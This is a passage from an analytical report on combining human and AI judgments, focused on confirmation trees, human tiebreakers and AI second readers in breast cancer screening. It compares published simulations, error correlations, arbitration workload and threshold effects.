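The limit of 94.1% assumes that all three parties err independently. In practice their errors tend to overlap. On a set of AI safety tasks, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors. That was lower than the 0.60 between two AI models, so a human was the more useful second opinion. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found positively correlated errors between people and language models on forecasting and social science questions. Asking the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

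Byun and Wilder also prove that overlap matters more when nobody knows exactly how good the AI is. A person who knows how the AI's answers relate to the truth can gain from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, a person whose errors are positively correlated with the AI's can be sure of gaining only if the AI is good enough and their own judgment is noisy enough to make up for the correlation.

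In a confirmation tree, overlap between the two humans matters too, because a tiebreaker who repeats the first human's mistake will overrule a correct AI. Berger and colleagues model this by treating the first human as a leader. The AI and the second human each copy the leader's answer with some probability and otherwise judge independently. The copying probability is set to produce a chosen value of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the parties' accuracies would produce by chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With the same 80% humans and 90% AI, their formulas give:

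| Kappa between humans | Kappa between human and AI | Tree | Majority of three humans | Human readings in the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 92.8% | 89.6% | 1.26 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 90.2% | 86.1% | 1.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 89.0% | 86.1% | 1.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 86.7% | 83.5% | 1.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 85.8% | 83.5% | 1.16 |

A kappa of 0.2 for both pairs is enough to lower the tree's accuracy below the AI's 90%, but the tree still beats the human majority in every row. If humans resemble each other much more than they resemble the AI, the tree can beat the majority even when the AI is slightly less accurate than a human.

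A tiebreaker is most useful when human and AI errors cluster around different kinds of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found this pattern on some datasets, but some of those had only 5 to 14 cases in which the human was right and the AI wrong, too few for firm conclusions.

### An arbitrator in the screening example

The accuracy formula also works for sick people alone, with sensitivity in place of accuracy, and for healthy people alone, with specificity. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, suppose the 1,148 disputed cases go to an arbitrator who is as good as the first human (80% sensitivity and 95% specificity) and errs independently. The arbitrator finds 23 of the 29 sick people among them and raises 56 false alarms. Adding the people whom both the first human and the AI flagged brings the totals to 91 sick people found and 91 false alarms.

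| Who decides | Cases found (of 100) | False alarms | Human readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human alone | 80 | 495 | 10,000 |
| Believe-the-positive | 97 | 1,153 | 10,000 |
| Believe-the-negative | 68 | 35 | 10,000 |
| Human and AI, with a human arbitrator | 91 | 91 | 11,148 |
| Two humans, with a human arbitrator | 90 | 72 | about 20,970 |

Unlike the two automatic rules, arbitration improves on the single human in both columns. It also performs nearly as well as double reading by humans, using a little over half as many readings.

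These results are better than a clinic should expect, because the example assumes that the arbitrator reads disputed images as accurately as ordinary ones. If one reader has misread a healthy woman's mammogram, it probably shows something that looks like cancer, and a cancer that one reader has missed is probably faint. The arbitrator in the example recalls only 7% of disputed cases, whereas the Coventry, Dublin and Norwegian services recalled between 25% and 40%.

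The Norwegian records allow a more realistic estimate. The meetings there caught 697 of the 1,037 cancers found among the disputed cases by the next screening visit, a sensitivity of about 67%, and recalled about 23% of the women without cancer. An arbitrator with those rates would bring the example to 87 cases found and 296 false alarms. Both figures are still better than the single human's, but the false alarms are more than three times the independent arbitrator's. This estimate is rougher, partly because the Norwegian disputes were between two radiologists.

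### Six datasets: the tree against a human majority

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing datasets in which many people and an AI had judged the same cases. Two datasets each contain 100 images of skin lesions, read by 157 dermatologists in one and 145 in the other. The others contain judgments of deepfake videos, predictions of whether defendants would be rearrested, and, in two datasets, geopolitical forecasts. For each case, the researchers formed every ordered pair of people. If the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person's recorded answer settled the case.

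The "tiebreakers" in these tests didn't actually break ties, because they judged each case without knowing of any dispute. Someone who knows that a case is disputed may look more carefully or may become more inclined to flag it, and recorded judgments can't show which of these happens.

The tree was more accurate than a majority of three humans in all six datasets. The gain ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrest to 10.4 for one of the skin lesion sets, and the tree used 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It also beat majorities of 15 people. The researchers chose the AI threshold that made the tree most accurate, which could have inflated the result, but the differences held when they chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others. Accuracy is a crude measure for the skin lesions because only 20 of the 100 in each set were melanomas, so calling every lesion harmless would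 be 80% accurate.

The AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, which fits the theory. The people tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and in five of the six datasets they resembled each other more than they resembled the AI. When Berger and colleagues put the measured accuracies and correlations into their model, every dataset fell in the region where the tree should beat the human majority but not the AI. They defend the human tiebreaker partly on other grounds, such as legal accountability, public trust and the risk that an AI will fail unexpectedly.

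Earlier tests were more favourable. In *Confirmation trees*, the tree diagnosed skin lesions better than both the experts and the algorithm. Berger, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *In search for complementarity*, found that the tree could beat the algorithm when the people were highly skilled, because skilled people disagreed with the algorithm in cases where it was wrong. Whether a human tiebreaker improves on the AI therefore depends heavily on the human and the AI, and a result from one pairing may not hold with a better model.

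### Ten datasets: the tree against showing people the advice

Most organisations that use AI alongside experts show the AI's answer to the person handling the case, who then decides without a tiebreaker. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with this arrangement on ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopy, and judging whether headlines were true.

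The tree had the higher average accuracy in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. In four of the ten, the margin of error included no difference. The price was a second human in 20% to 49% of cases. (The results section gives the range as 22% to 49%, but the supplementary data show 20% for the expert colonoscopists.)

The advantage came from the disagreements, which made up about a third of all cases:

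| Type of dispute | Share of all cases | Right answer when people see the advice | Right answer from the tiebreaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, first human wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first human right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People mostly stuck to their own answer. They adopted the AI's advice only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but their reluctance to switch also led them to reject 80% of the wrong advice. Tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI 71% of the time but rejected a wrong one only 47% of the time.

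At these rates, people with advice would get about 17 or 18 of the 34 disputes in 100 typical cases right, and tiebreakers would get 21 right. The tree does better because the AI was right in most of the disputes. With the same rates, the tree would lose its advantage if the AI were right in fewer than about 47% of them.

Always following the AI would also have got 21 of the 34 right. On these averages, the tiebreakers did better than people with advice but no better than the AI alone. They were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than when it was right. If errors were independent, they would have been equally accurate in both types of dispute. Presumably, many of the cases the AI got wrong were hard for people too.

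In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without the AI, so nobody's own first answer was on record. For these datasets, the researchers inferred how often people adopted advice from the difference between the two groups.

### Why people make poor use of advice

People can go wrong with advice by being unable to tell good advice from bad, or by taking too little or too much of it overall. Berger and colleagues separate these two errors with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone distinguishes a signal (here, correct advice) from noise.

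Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt, and F the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt. If people never change an answer on which the AI agrees with them, their accuracy with advice is

hm + h(1 − m)(1 − F) + (1 − h)mH.

The model converts H and F into z-scores, the points on a standard normal curve below which those shares of the area lie. The ability to tell good advice from bad is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the bias against taking advice is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A d′ of zero means people adopt good and bad advice equally often, and a positive c means they tend to reject advice of either kind.

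The average rates in the ten datasets (H of 34% and F of 20%) correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were poor at telling good advice from bad, and they accepted too little advice overall. If the humans were 80% accurate and the AI 90% accurate, those rates would give an accuracy of 84.5%. Accepting all the advice would raise that to 90%, even if people got no better at telling good advice from bad.

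The tree fits the same formula. An independent tiebreaker who is right 80% of the time sides with the AI in 80% of the disputes where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. This corresponds to a d′ of 1.68 and no bias. A person with advice and no bias either way would have to match the tree by judging the AI's answer as accurately as a fresh reader judges the case.

The model correctly predicted which approach would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. In 16 of the 41, people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues count the tree as better in 11 of those 16, about equal in two and worse in three, although in seven of the 11 the difference was within the margin of error.

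All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. When the first human disagrees with a correct AI answer, a tiebreaker this close to chance rejects that answer about half the time. By the formula, the tree is about 70% accurate, and human tiebreaking starts to do harm once the AI's accuracy passes 52%.

The tree still beat plain advice on this task, because people who saw only the AI's answer gave it too little weight. The tree did worse than advice that came with a statement of the AI's accuracy (by 6 points), a heatmap of the important words (by 4 points) or example reviews (by about 1 point, which could be chance). Where the AI is much better than the people, getting them to follow it more often can work better than adding another person.

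### Who should break the tie

Tiebreakers read only a minority of cases, so a service can reserve its best readers for that job. Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI and calculated how the tree compared with advice for each combination. The figures are percentage points gained or lost by using the tree:

| First human | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
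| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Showing the first person the AI's advice worked better than using a weak tiebreaker. The gains from a strong tiebreaker are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers ranked people on the same unaided answers they then used to break ties. A lucky guess therefore raised both a person's rank and their measured accuracy as a tiebreaker.

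A person's ability to correct the AI may also depend on their expertise. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which a current AI model classified skin lesions better than readers with less than three years of experience, but not as well as experts with more than ten. A dermatology service that used junior readers as tiebreakers for such a model could easily be less accurate than the model alone.

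### What happens if the AI is bad

If the AI is only as accurate as a coin toss, the tree is as accurate as a single human, but the service pays for an extra reading in half of all cases. If the AI is worse than a coin toss, the tree is less accurate than a single human, because the AI sometimes agrees with the first human's mistakes and so prevents a second look.

When the answer is a score instead of a yes or no, a bad AI can also distort the result directly. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025), Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues studied this at the drug company Novartis, using X-rays from two trials of a treatment for inflammatory arthritis of the spine. They compared ordinary double reading with two ways of using an AI. In one, the AI replaced the second reader and its score counted towards the final score. In the other, the AI's score only determined whether a second human read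 the images, and the final score came from humans alone.

| Design | Patients needing a second human reader | Patients needing arbitration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two humans | 100% | 49% |
| AI as second reader | 0% | 60% |
| AI only triggers a second human reader | 60% | 39% |

With the trained AI, all three designs gave average spinal damage scores of around 10. Chen and colleagues then replaced the AI with a program that guessed at random. The average rose to 18.9 in the design that counted the AI's score. In the design that used the AI only to trigger a second human reading, the final scores stayed close to the human ones, but the cost rose back to that of double reading. Leaving the AI out of the final score requires more human readings when the AI is good, but it can still be the cheaper of the two AI designs if arbitration is expensive. In this trial, it was cheaper once an arbitration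 cost about three times as much as a second reading.

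## Simulated double reading on past mammograms

Screening services keep their old mammograms, along with each reader's decision and, after a few years, a record of which women turned out to have cancer. Researchers can run an AI on these images, substitute its answers for the second reader's, and see where they differ from the first reader's stored answers to calculate what would have happened if the AI had been the second reader. Most of this work dates from before 2025. In 2022, for example, Larsen, Aglen and colleagues tested 11 ways of combining an AI with radiologists on 122,969 Norwegian examinations.

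When the first reader and the AI agree, the simulation uses their answer. Suppose instead that two radiologists cleared a woman in 2014 and the AI now flags her mammogram. With the AI as second reader, her case would have gone to an arbitrator, but no arbitrator looked at it in 2014 because the two radiologists agreed. Most of the disagreements that an AI creates are like this. The researchers have to assume a verdict for each one, and the same AI can seem to miss cancers or find extra ones depending on what they assume.

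### Siding with the original readers

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated an AI second reader on 275,900 cases from the UK and Hungary. The AI was Mia version 2.0, made by Kheiron Medical Technologies, whose staff were among the authors. It disagreed with the first reader in 12.3% of cases, while the original pairs of human readers had disagreed with each other in 3.3%.

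If the service had arbitrated a case at the time, Sharma and colleagues reused that verdict. Otherwise they used the second reader's answer. This sounds neutral, but a case usually went without arbitration because the second reader had agreed with the first. Using the second reader's answer then means ruling against the AI every time. Here is how the rule works at a site that arbitrated only disagreements:

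| First reader | Second reader | AI | Simulated outcome | Change from what really happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Clear | Clear | Cleared | None |
| Clear | Clear | Flag | Cleared | None |
| Clear | Flag | Clear | Cleared | May lose a recall |
| Clear | Flag | Flag | Old arbitration verdict | None |
| Flag | Clear | Clear | Old arbitration verdict | None |
| Flag | Clear | Flag | Recalled | May add a recall |
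| Flag | Flag | Clear | Recalled | None |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | Recalled | None |

The outcome can change only where the two humans disagreed and the AI matched the first reader, except at sites that also arbitrated agreed recalls. At those sites, the simulation can also restore a recall that an arbitrator had cancelled. Because the humans disagreed in so few cases, the simulated programme was bound to resemble the real one closely.

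In the UK, the recall rate stayed at 3.8% and sensitivity fell from 86.1% to 83.9%. In Hungary, the recall rate fell from 9.2% to 7.8% and sensitivity fell from 88.8% to 87.5%. Under this rule, a lower recall rate can only come from no longer recalling women whom the second reader alone had flagged.

Sharma and colleagues counted a result as non-inferior if it was no more than 10% worse than human double reading, in relative terms. That margin is easy to meet here, because first readers had flagged 2,086 of the 2,310 cancers found at screening (90.3%), and the rule would recall all of those women even if the AI never flagged anyone. With the real AI, sensitivity was 97% to 99% of its level under human double reading at every site.

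The rule also discards most of what the AI might add. The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, while first readers had flagged 26. In the simulation, only 27 of those 111 led to a recall, as did 37 of the 177 next-round cancers that the AI flagged. Sharma and colleagues therefore describe their detection figures as lower bounds. They add that second readers were less accurate than arbitrators, particularly in sensitivity.

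That argument is reasonable for cancers that only the AI flagged, but the rule makes the AI look better in other ways. If both humans cleared a woman, an AI flag can't get her recalled, so the simulation leaves out the AI's extra false alarms as well as the extra cancers it flagged. If both humans flagged a cancer that the AI cleared, the simulation always recalls the woman. A real arbitrator would see one flag and one clearance, and might sometimes accept the AI's clearance.

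### Drawing the verdicts at random

In *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation* (2024), Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell studied 108,970 screens from Western Australia, including 20,120 on which a radiologist and the AI disagreed and nobody had arbitrated. They simulated the missing verdicts 1,000 times, drawing each at random. The probability of recall depended on whether the woman had a cancer found by the programme, an interval cancer or no cancer, and they varied these probabilities to test a range of possibilities.

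Marinovich, Wylie and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, had already simulated the same programme. According to the review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, that earlier simulation reused old verdicts in the same way as Sharma and colleagues. The results differ a great deal:

| How disputes end | Cancers found per 1,000 screens |
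| --- | --- |
| Actual double reading by humans | 6.97 |
| AI as a reader, old arbitration verdicts or second readings | 6.37 |
| AI as a reader, random verdicts, every disputed cancer recalled | 7.30 |

The two AI results differ by about 100 cancers on the same 108,970 screens, with one below the real programme's result and the other above it. Most or all of that gap comes from verdicts that no arbitrator gave. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a 17.7% increase in cancer detection from simulating Google's AI as a second reader in the NHS. That increase is also sensitive to how disputes are resolved.

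Arbitrators would need to recall at least 63% of the women with interval cancers in these disputes for the AI to have more than a 95% chance of beating the programme's detection rate. This assumes they also recall every woman whose cancer the programme had found. If they recall only 80% of those women, the 63% minimum for interval cancers rises to 91%.

Arbitration is difficult under these conditions because, to recall a woman with an interval cancer, an arbitrator would usually have to accept a finding that two radiologists had passed over. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), real readers arbitrating AI flags overruled the AI on some interval and next-round cancers.

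False alarms are a tighter constraint. If arbitrators recalled more than 6.5% of the women without cancer in these disputes, the overall recall rate would rise above the programme's actual 3.38%. The Norwegian meetings recalled about 23% of such women when two radiologists disagreed. At that rate, recall in Western Australia would be about 6.4%, nearly double the actual rate. Arbitrators might well dismiss the AI's flags more readily than a colleague's, because many of the AI's flags fall on mammograms that looked normal to two radiologists, but how much more readily is unknown.

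The disagreement rate doesn't depend on any of these guesses. If the first reader worked without the AI, a simulation can measure the rate directly for a particular AI, threshold and group of readers. It can also estimate the limits of what arbitration could achieve, by assuming that arbitrators get every disputed cancer right or that they never uphold a flag from the AI alone. It can't show where a real service would fall between those limits, so it can't establish the final accuracy.

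Another approach is to give simulated arbitrators the accuracy of real ones. In the Australian state of Victoria, the third readers who arbitrate recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer whose cases reached them and cleared 56.3% of the women without cancer. A simulation on 149,105 Victorian screens generated verdicts at those rates. In the simulation, replacing one reader with an AI found 33 more cancers (a 3.1% increase) and produced 354 fewer false alarms.

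The 97.5% figure is probably too high. Third readers achieved it on cases that another radiologist had flagged, and cancers that no radiologist flagged are likely to be fainter. The figure also excludes cancers found only at the next screening visit. The Norwegian figures include those, and the meetings there caught about 67% of disputed cancers. Using the second reader's original answer as a substitute is probably too pessimistic, because two radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers and the second reader didn't know that anyone would dispute the case.

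### Asking a second reader before an arbitrator

Sending disputed cases to an ordinary second reader first mostly avoids the problem of missing verdicts. *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) simulated this on 280,594 cases from seven sites in two countries. If the AI agrees with the first reader, its output counts as the second reading. If it disagrees, a second human reads the case and the service then follows its usual procedure, with an arbitrator if the two humans differ.

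This resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, except that a second human who sides with the AI doesn't settle the case. The researchers could use real decisions throughout because a second reader had read every case at the time, and an arbitrator had ruled wherever the two humans disagreed. They only had to assume that second readers would make the same decisions if the AI sent them only disputed cases.

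The AI and the first reader disagreed in 35,199 cases (13%), so second readers would have had 87% fewer cases to read. Of these, 5,056 (2% of all cases) still needed arbitration, because the second reader usually agreed with the first. At the sites in Sharma and colleagues' study, second readers could see the first reader's answer, which may have made them more likely to agree.

This procedure produces the same final decisions as Sharma and colleagues' rule, because both use the second reader's answer if it matches the first reader's and the arbitrator's verdict if it doesn't. So the accuracy that Sharma and colleagues report for sending disputes straight to arbitration is the accuracy of this more cautious procedure, in which a second human reads the disputed mammograms first.

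The workloads differ, however. Sending every dispute straight to arbitration requires 35,199 arbitrations, while asking a second reader first requires 35,199 ordinary readings and 5,056 arbitrations. The second option takes less time if an arbitration takes more than about 1.2 times as long as an ordinary reading. An arbitration in which two or more people meet almost certainly does.

Arbitration time also determines how much work an AI saves a service. Sharma and colleagues estimate that sending disputes straight to arbitration would cut human workload by 44.8% if an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary reading, and by 30.0% if it takes four times as long. On their figures, the AI saves one reading per case but adds nine arbitrations per 100 cases, so there would be no saving if an arbitration took about 11 times as long as an ordinary reading.

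In the earlier Western Australian simulation, the AI added about 15 arbitrations per 100 screens, so the saving would disappear if each arbitration took about seven times as long as a single reading. A panel of five radiologists would reach that if each spent a little longer than usual on a case. Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a second reader may simply move the work to arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) adds that simulations may underestimate how much arbitration an AI will cause.

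### Recalling on either flag

Some simulations have no arbitrator and recall the patient if either the human reader or the AI flags the mammogram (believe-the-positive), so they don't have to assume what an arbitrator would decide. Sossavi and colleagues separate these from simulations with arbitration, and this distinction explains much of the disagreement about whether AI raises recall rates.

Across the studies in their review that used AI as an independent reader, cancer detection was about the same as with human double reading (ratio 0.98). Recall was 12% higher on average, but the margin of error ran from 10% lower to 39% higher. That average isn't very informative, because it mixes different rules for settling disputes. In a German simulation by Heywang-Köbrunner and colleagues, the either-flag rule recalled 25.45% of women, compared with 13.36% under double reading, and both found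 the same 115 cancers. Both recall rates are unusually high, partly because the service had to recall some women, such as those with a lump, whatever their mammograms showed. The 25.45% is also a maximum, since the researchers didn't simulate a consensus meeting.

*Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* (2024) tested both approaches on 18,421 Turkish screens. Recalling every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the AI found 4.56 cancers per 1,000 screens. Having a second radiologist reread the flagged cases found 5.48, with slightly fewer recalls. A second radiologist can only remove women from the flagged group, but the version with rereading found more cancers because it used a lower AI threshold, which flagged more cases. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rereading.

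*Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025) covers 31 studies, grouped by the AI's role. It reports sensitivity gains of up to nine percentage points when the AI is a second reader or works within double reading. A service needs to know how a study resolved disagreements before it can expect a similar gain.

The largest recent example of a high recall rate comes from the Netherlands. Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* describes a 2025 study of 42,236 mammograms, led by Ritse Mann of Radboud University Medical Center. Double reading had recalled 1,244 women (2.9%). One reader plus the AI, apparently with no arbitration, would have recalled 2,112 (5.0%).

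The 2,112 recalled mammograms included 282 of the 291 cancers that double reading had found, plus 29 interval cancers and 38 that came to light later. That is at most 58 more cancers for 868 more recalls, or at least 15 extra recalls per extra cancer. The share of recalled mammograms with cancer was 17% (349 of 2,112), not the 5% that Allegretto gives, which seems to be the recall rate. The researchers called for an effective arbitration process to deal with the extra flags. They used Transpara 1.7.0, which Danish researchers were already testing in 2022, so current products may produce quite different numbers.

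### Which cancers count

In an archive, screen-detected cancers are by definition those the original readers found, so human double reading scores 100% on them and an AI can only match it or do worse. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023) shows the size of this effect in a Danish simulation on 257,671 screens. The AI replaced the first reader, and its threshold matched the average first reader's sensitivity.

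| Cancers | Human double reading | With AI as first reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen-detected (1,479) | 1,479 | 1,425 |
| Interval (562) | 30 | 130 |
| All (2,041) | 1,509 (73.9%) | 1,555 (76.2%) |

Double reading with the AI found 54 fewer screen-detected cancers than double reading without it, but 46 more cancers in total when interval cancers are included, which implies that it found 100 interval cancers. The AI alone had flagged 139, so the simulated arbitration must have upheld most of those flags, whereas about a quarter were upheld in Sharma and colleagues' simulation.

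Flagging an interval cancer doesn't always lead to a diagnosis. In this table, 30 interval cancers count as flagged by human double reading, presumably because the service recalled those women and further tests found nothing at the time. Further tests would also have found nothing in some of the women the AI flagged. Some cancers may also count as flagged by the AI even though it marked a different part of the breast from where they later appeared.

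There is also a bias against the AI, because a flag on a cancer that nobody has yet diagnosed counts as a false alarm. In Healthcare in Europe, Suzanne van Winkel, a PhD candidate who worked on the Dutch study, describes AI "false positives" that often turned out to be tumours on a later scan. The Dutch researchers also argue that finding these cancers earlier doesn't add to overdiagnosis, since the cancers were eventually found anyway. This is fair for the cancers they counted, but it doesn't cover AI flags on slow-growing cancers that would otherwise never have been found.

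### Readers who are swayed by the AI

The simulations so far assume that people would have made the same decisions with an AI involved. The Victorian simulation also varied this assumption, after first comparing several ways of using the AI with readers who weren't influenced by it:

| Use of the AI | Change in cancers found | Change in false alarms | Change in human readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
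| Replaces one of the two readers | +33 | −354 | −48% |
| Decides the clearest cases alone, with human double reading for the rest | +25 | −779 | −81% |
| Sends low-scoring cases to one reader and the rest to two | −35 | +425 | −46% |

An AI working alone had a sensitivity of 75.0%, compared with 79.8% for human double reading at the same specificity. A single radiologist advised by the AI also did worse than double reading.

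The simulation then assumed that readers who disagreed with the AI would switch to its answer in some share of cases. In one version they switched only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third whether it was right or wrong. This affected the arrangement that sends low-scoring cases to one reader the most, because every reader sees the AI's output. Its sensitivity would be 3.4 percentage points above that of human double reading if readers accepted half of the AI's corrections, but could fall 6.7 points below if they adopted its mistakes instead.

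When the AI replaces one reader, only the arbitrator sees its answer. Good advice then adds little sensitivity, because the simulated arbitrators already catch nearly every cancer that reaches them. Bad advice does less damage than in the other arrangement. Arbitrators would have to switch to the AI's answer in roughly 30% of their disagreements with it before sensitivity fell below that of human double reading, whether they switched regardless of who was right or only when the AI was wrong. But this margin depends on arbitrators catching 97.5% of the cancers they see before the AI influences them. If they caught only 67%, as the Norwegian meetings did, the margin would be much smaller, and perhaps zero.

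## How the AI threshold sets the number of disagreements and their cost

Anyone simulating double reading with an AI must first choose the AI's threshold for flagging a case. Depending on that threshold, the same software can produce a few hundred or a few thousand disagreements on the same mammograms.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Take the earlier example of 10,000 people, 100 of them sick, and a human with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose the AI's scores form a bell curve among healthy people and another of the same width, higher up the scale, among sick people. Lowering the threshold then raises the AI's sensitivity and lowers its specificity. If the human and the AI err independently, the disagreements look like this (some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding):

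| AI specificity | AI sensitivity | AI-only flags | Human-only flags | Disagreements | Sick people among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 57% | 106 | 524 | 630 | 46 |
| 97% | 74% | 297 | 501 | 798 | 36 |
| 95% | 81% | 486 | 486 | 972 | 32 |
| 93% | 85% | 675 | 472 | 1,148 | 29 |
| 90% | 89% | 958 | 454 | 1,413 | 27 |
| 80% | 95% | 1,900 | 400 | 2,300 | 23 |

When the AI's threshold drops just far enough to flag one more healthy person, there is a 95% chance that the human cleared that person, which creates a disagreement, and a 5% chance that the human flagged them, which removes one. Each extra healthy person flagged therefore adds 0.9 disagreements on average. Each extra sick person flagged removes 0.6 on average, because the human flagged 80% of sick people.

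Healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1 here, so the first effect is much larger than the second. Losing one percentage point of specificity affects 99 healthy people and adds about 89 disagreements, while gaining one point of sensitivity affects one sick person. In every row, more than 90% of the disputed cases are healthy people.

A low disagreement rate isn't a sign of a good AI, though. An AI that never flagged anyone would disagree with the human only 575 times, once for each human flag.

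### The break-even point

Suppose an arbitration takes as much work as k ordinary readings. Let d₀ be the share of cases on which two humans disagree, and d₁ the share on which a human and the AI disagree. If the service arbitrates only disagreements, the work per case is:

- two humans: 2 + k·d₀ readings
- a human and an AI: 1 + k·d₁ readings

The AI saves 1 − k(d₁ − d₀) readings per case, where k is the work of one arbitration, measured in readings, and d₁ − d₀ is the rise in the disagreement rate. The saving is gone once that rise reaches 1/k, which is 20 percentage points if an arbitration takes as much work as five readings and 10 points if it takes as much as ten.

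Dividing the saving by 2 + k·d₀ gives the share of the workload saved. With the disagreement rates that Sharma and colleagues found, the formula gives the savings they reported.

In the 10,000-person example, two humans disagree on 9.7% of cases. At k = 5, the AI would have to flag more than a quarter of healthy people before it stopped saving work. A service that also arbitrates agreed recalls should use its arbitration rates in place of d₀ and d₁.

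k depends on who arbitrates and how. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) studied a screening centre in Aberdeen where an ordinary reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and an arbitration takes 60 to 120, so k is about 2 for a single arbitrator. The study's main design gave an extra review to cases that the AI flagged but routine reading had not recalled. This design would cut the number of human readings by 31% with one person at each extra review, 25% with two and 19% with three.

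AI flags may also be quicker to settle than ordinary disputes. About 90% of the 1,345 extra reviews in Aberdeen took a minute or less. If a lower threshold mainly adds flags that are easy to dismiss, k falls as the number of disagreements rises, and the formula overstates the cost.

### Arbitration at five NHS services

The largest recent count of extra arbitrations comes from *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, in which Kelly, Wilson and colleagues replaced the second reader with Google's AI at five NHS services. They tested its accuracy on 115,973 women. The workload figures also include women whose mammograms still had two human readers because the AI couldn't process them.

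| | Two humans | Human and AI | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening readings | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total, counting an arbitration as five readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The 60.3% rise amounts to 4,668 more arbitrations, compared with 115,973 readings saved. The arbitration rate rose from about 6% of cases to about 10%, well short of the 20-point limit. The saving would disappear only if each additional arbitration took as much work as about 25 readings.

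Kelly and colleagues took k = 5 from a 2005 study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds of readers' time and a single reading took 25 seconds. Those times are old, but the conclusion would change only if k were badly wrong.

The average covers services with different arbitration policies. Two of the five already arbitrated every recall, which leaves less room for an increase. In the companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, arbitrations rose by 142% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at one that arbitrated all recalls.

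Kelly and colleagues set each service's threshold using earlier mammograms from women outside the test, choosing the highest sensitivity that the service could tolerate clinically and operationally. For live use, they added that the AI's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and that the predicted arbitration rate should stay below 2.5 times the rate with humans alone. A service can check both limits within weeks, without waiting to learn who has cancer.

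The second limit is a multiple of a service's existing arbitration rate, whereas the break-even point is a fixed rise in percentage points. One of the five services arbitrated 3.9% of cases, so the limit would let its rate rise to just under 10%. At k = 5, the extra arbitrations would use up about 0.3 of the one reading saved per case. Another service arbitrated 12.1%, and a rise to 30% would use up about 0.9 of that reading. That service would probably reach the limit on recall first, but a service that mainly wants to save time would do better to cap the rise in percentage points.

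### When a threshold stops fitting

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the AI on the mammograms of 9,266 women at two London services without showing readers its output. After about two weeks, the AI was marking far more women for recall than the first readers were, so the researchers raised the threshold.

| | AI recall | First reader's recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
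| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The new threshold brought service 1 down to the two-point limit, but at service 2 the AI still recalled more than twice as many women as the first readers.

The disagreement rate must also lie between the difference and the sum of the AI's and the first reader's recall rates. At service 1, the two disagreed on between 7.5% and 15.1% of women with the original threshold, and between 2.0% and 11.4% with the new one.

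The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue about as well as before. In both the old data and the live test, it scored a breast with cancer higher than one without about 98% of the time. But the scores as a whole had shifted. The researchers had set the original threshold on mammograms from around 2016, and the services had since changed some of their equipment. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older machine from the same manufacturer. Human readers had also begun recalling a smaller share of women without cancer, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

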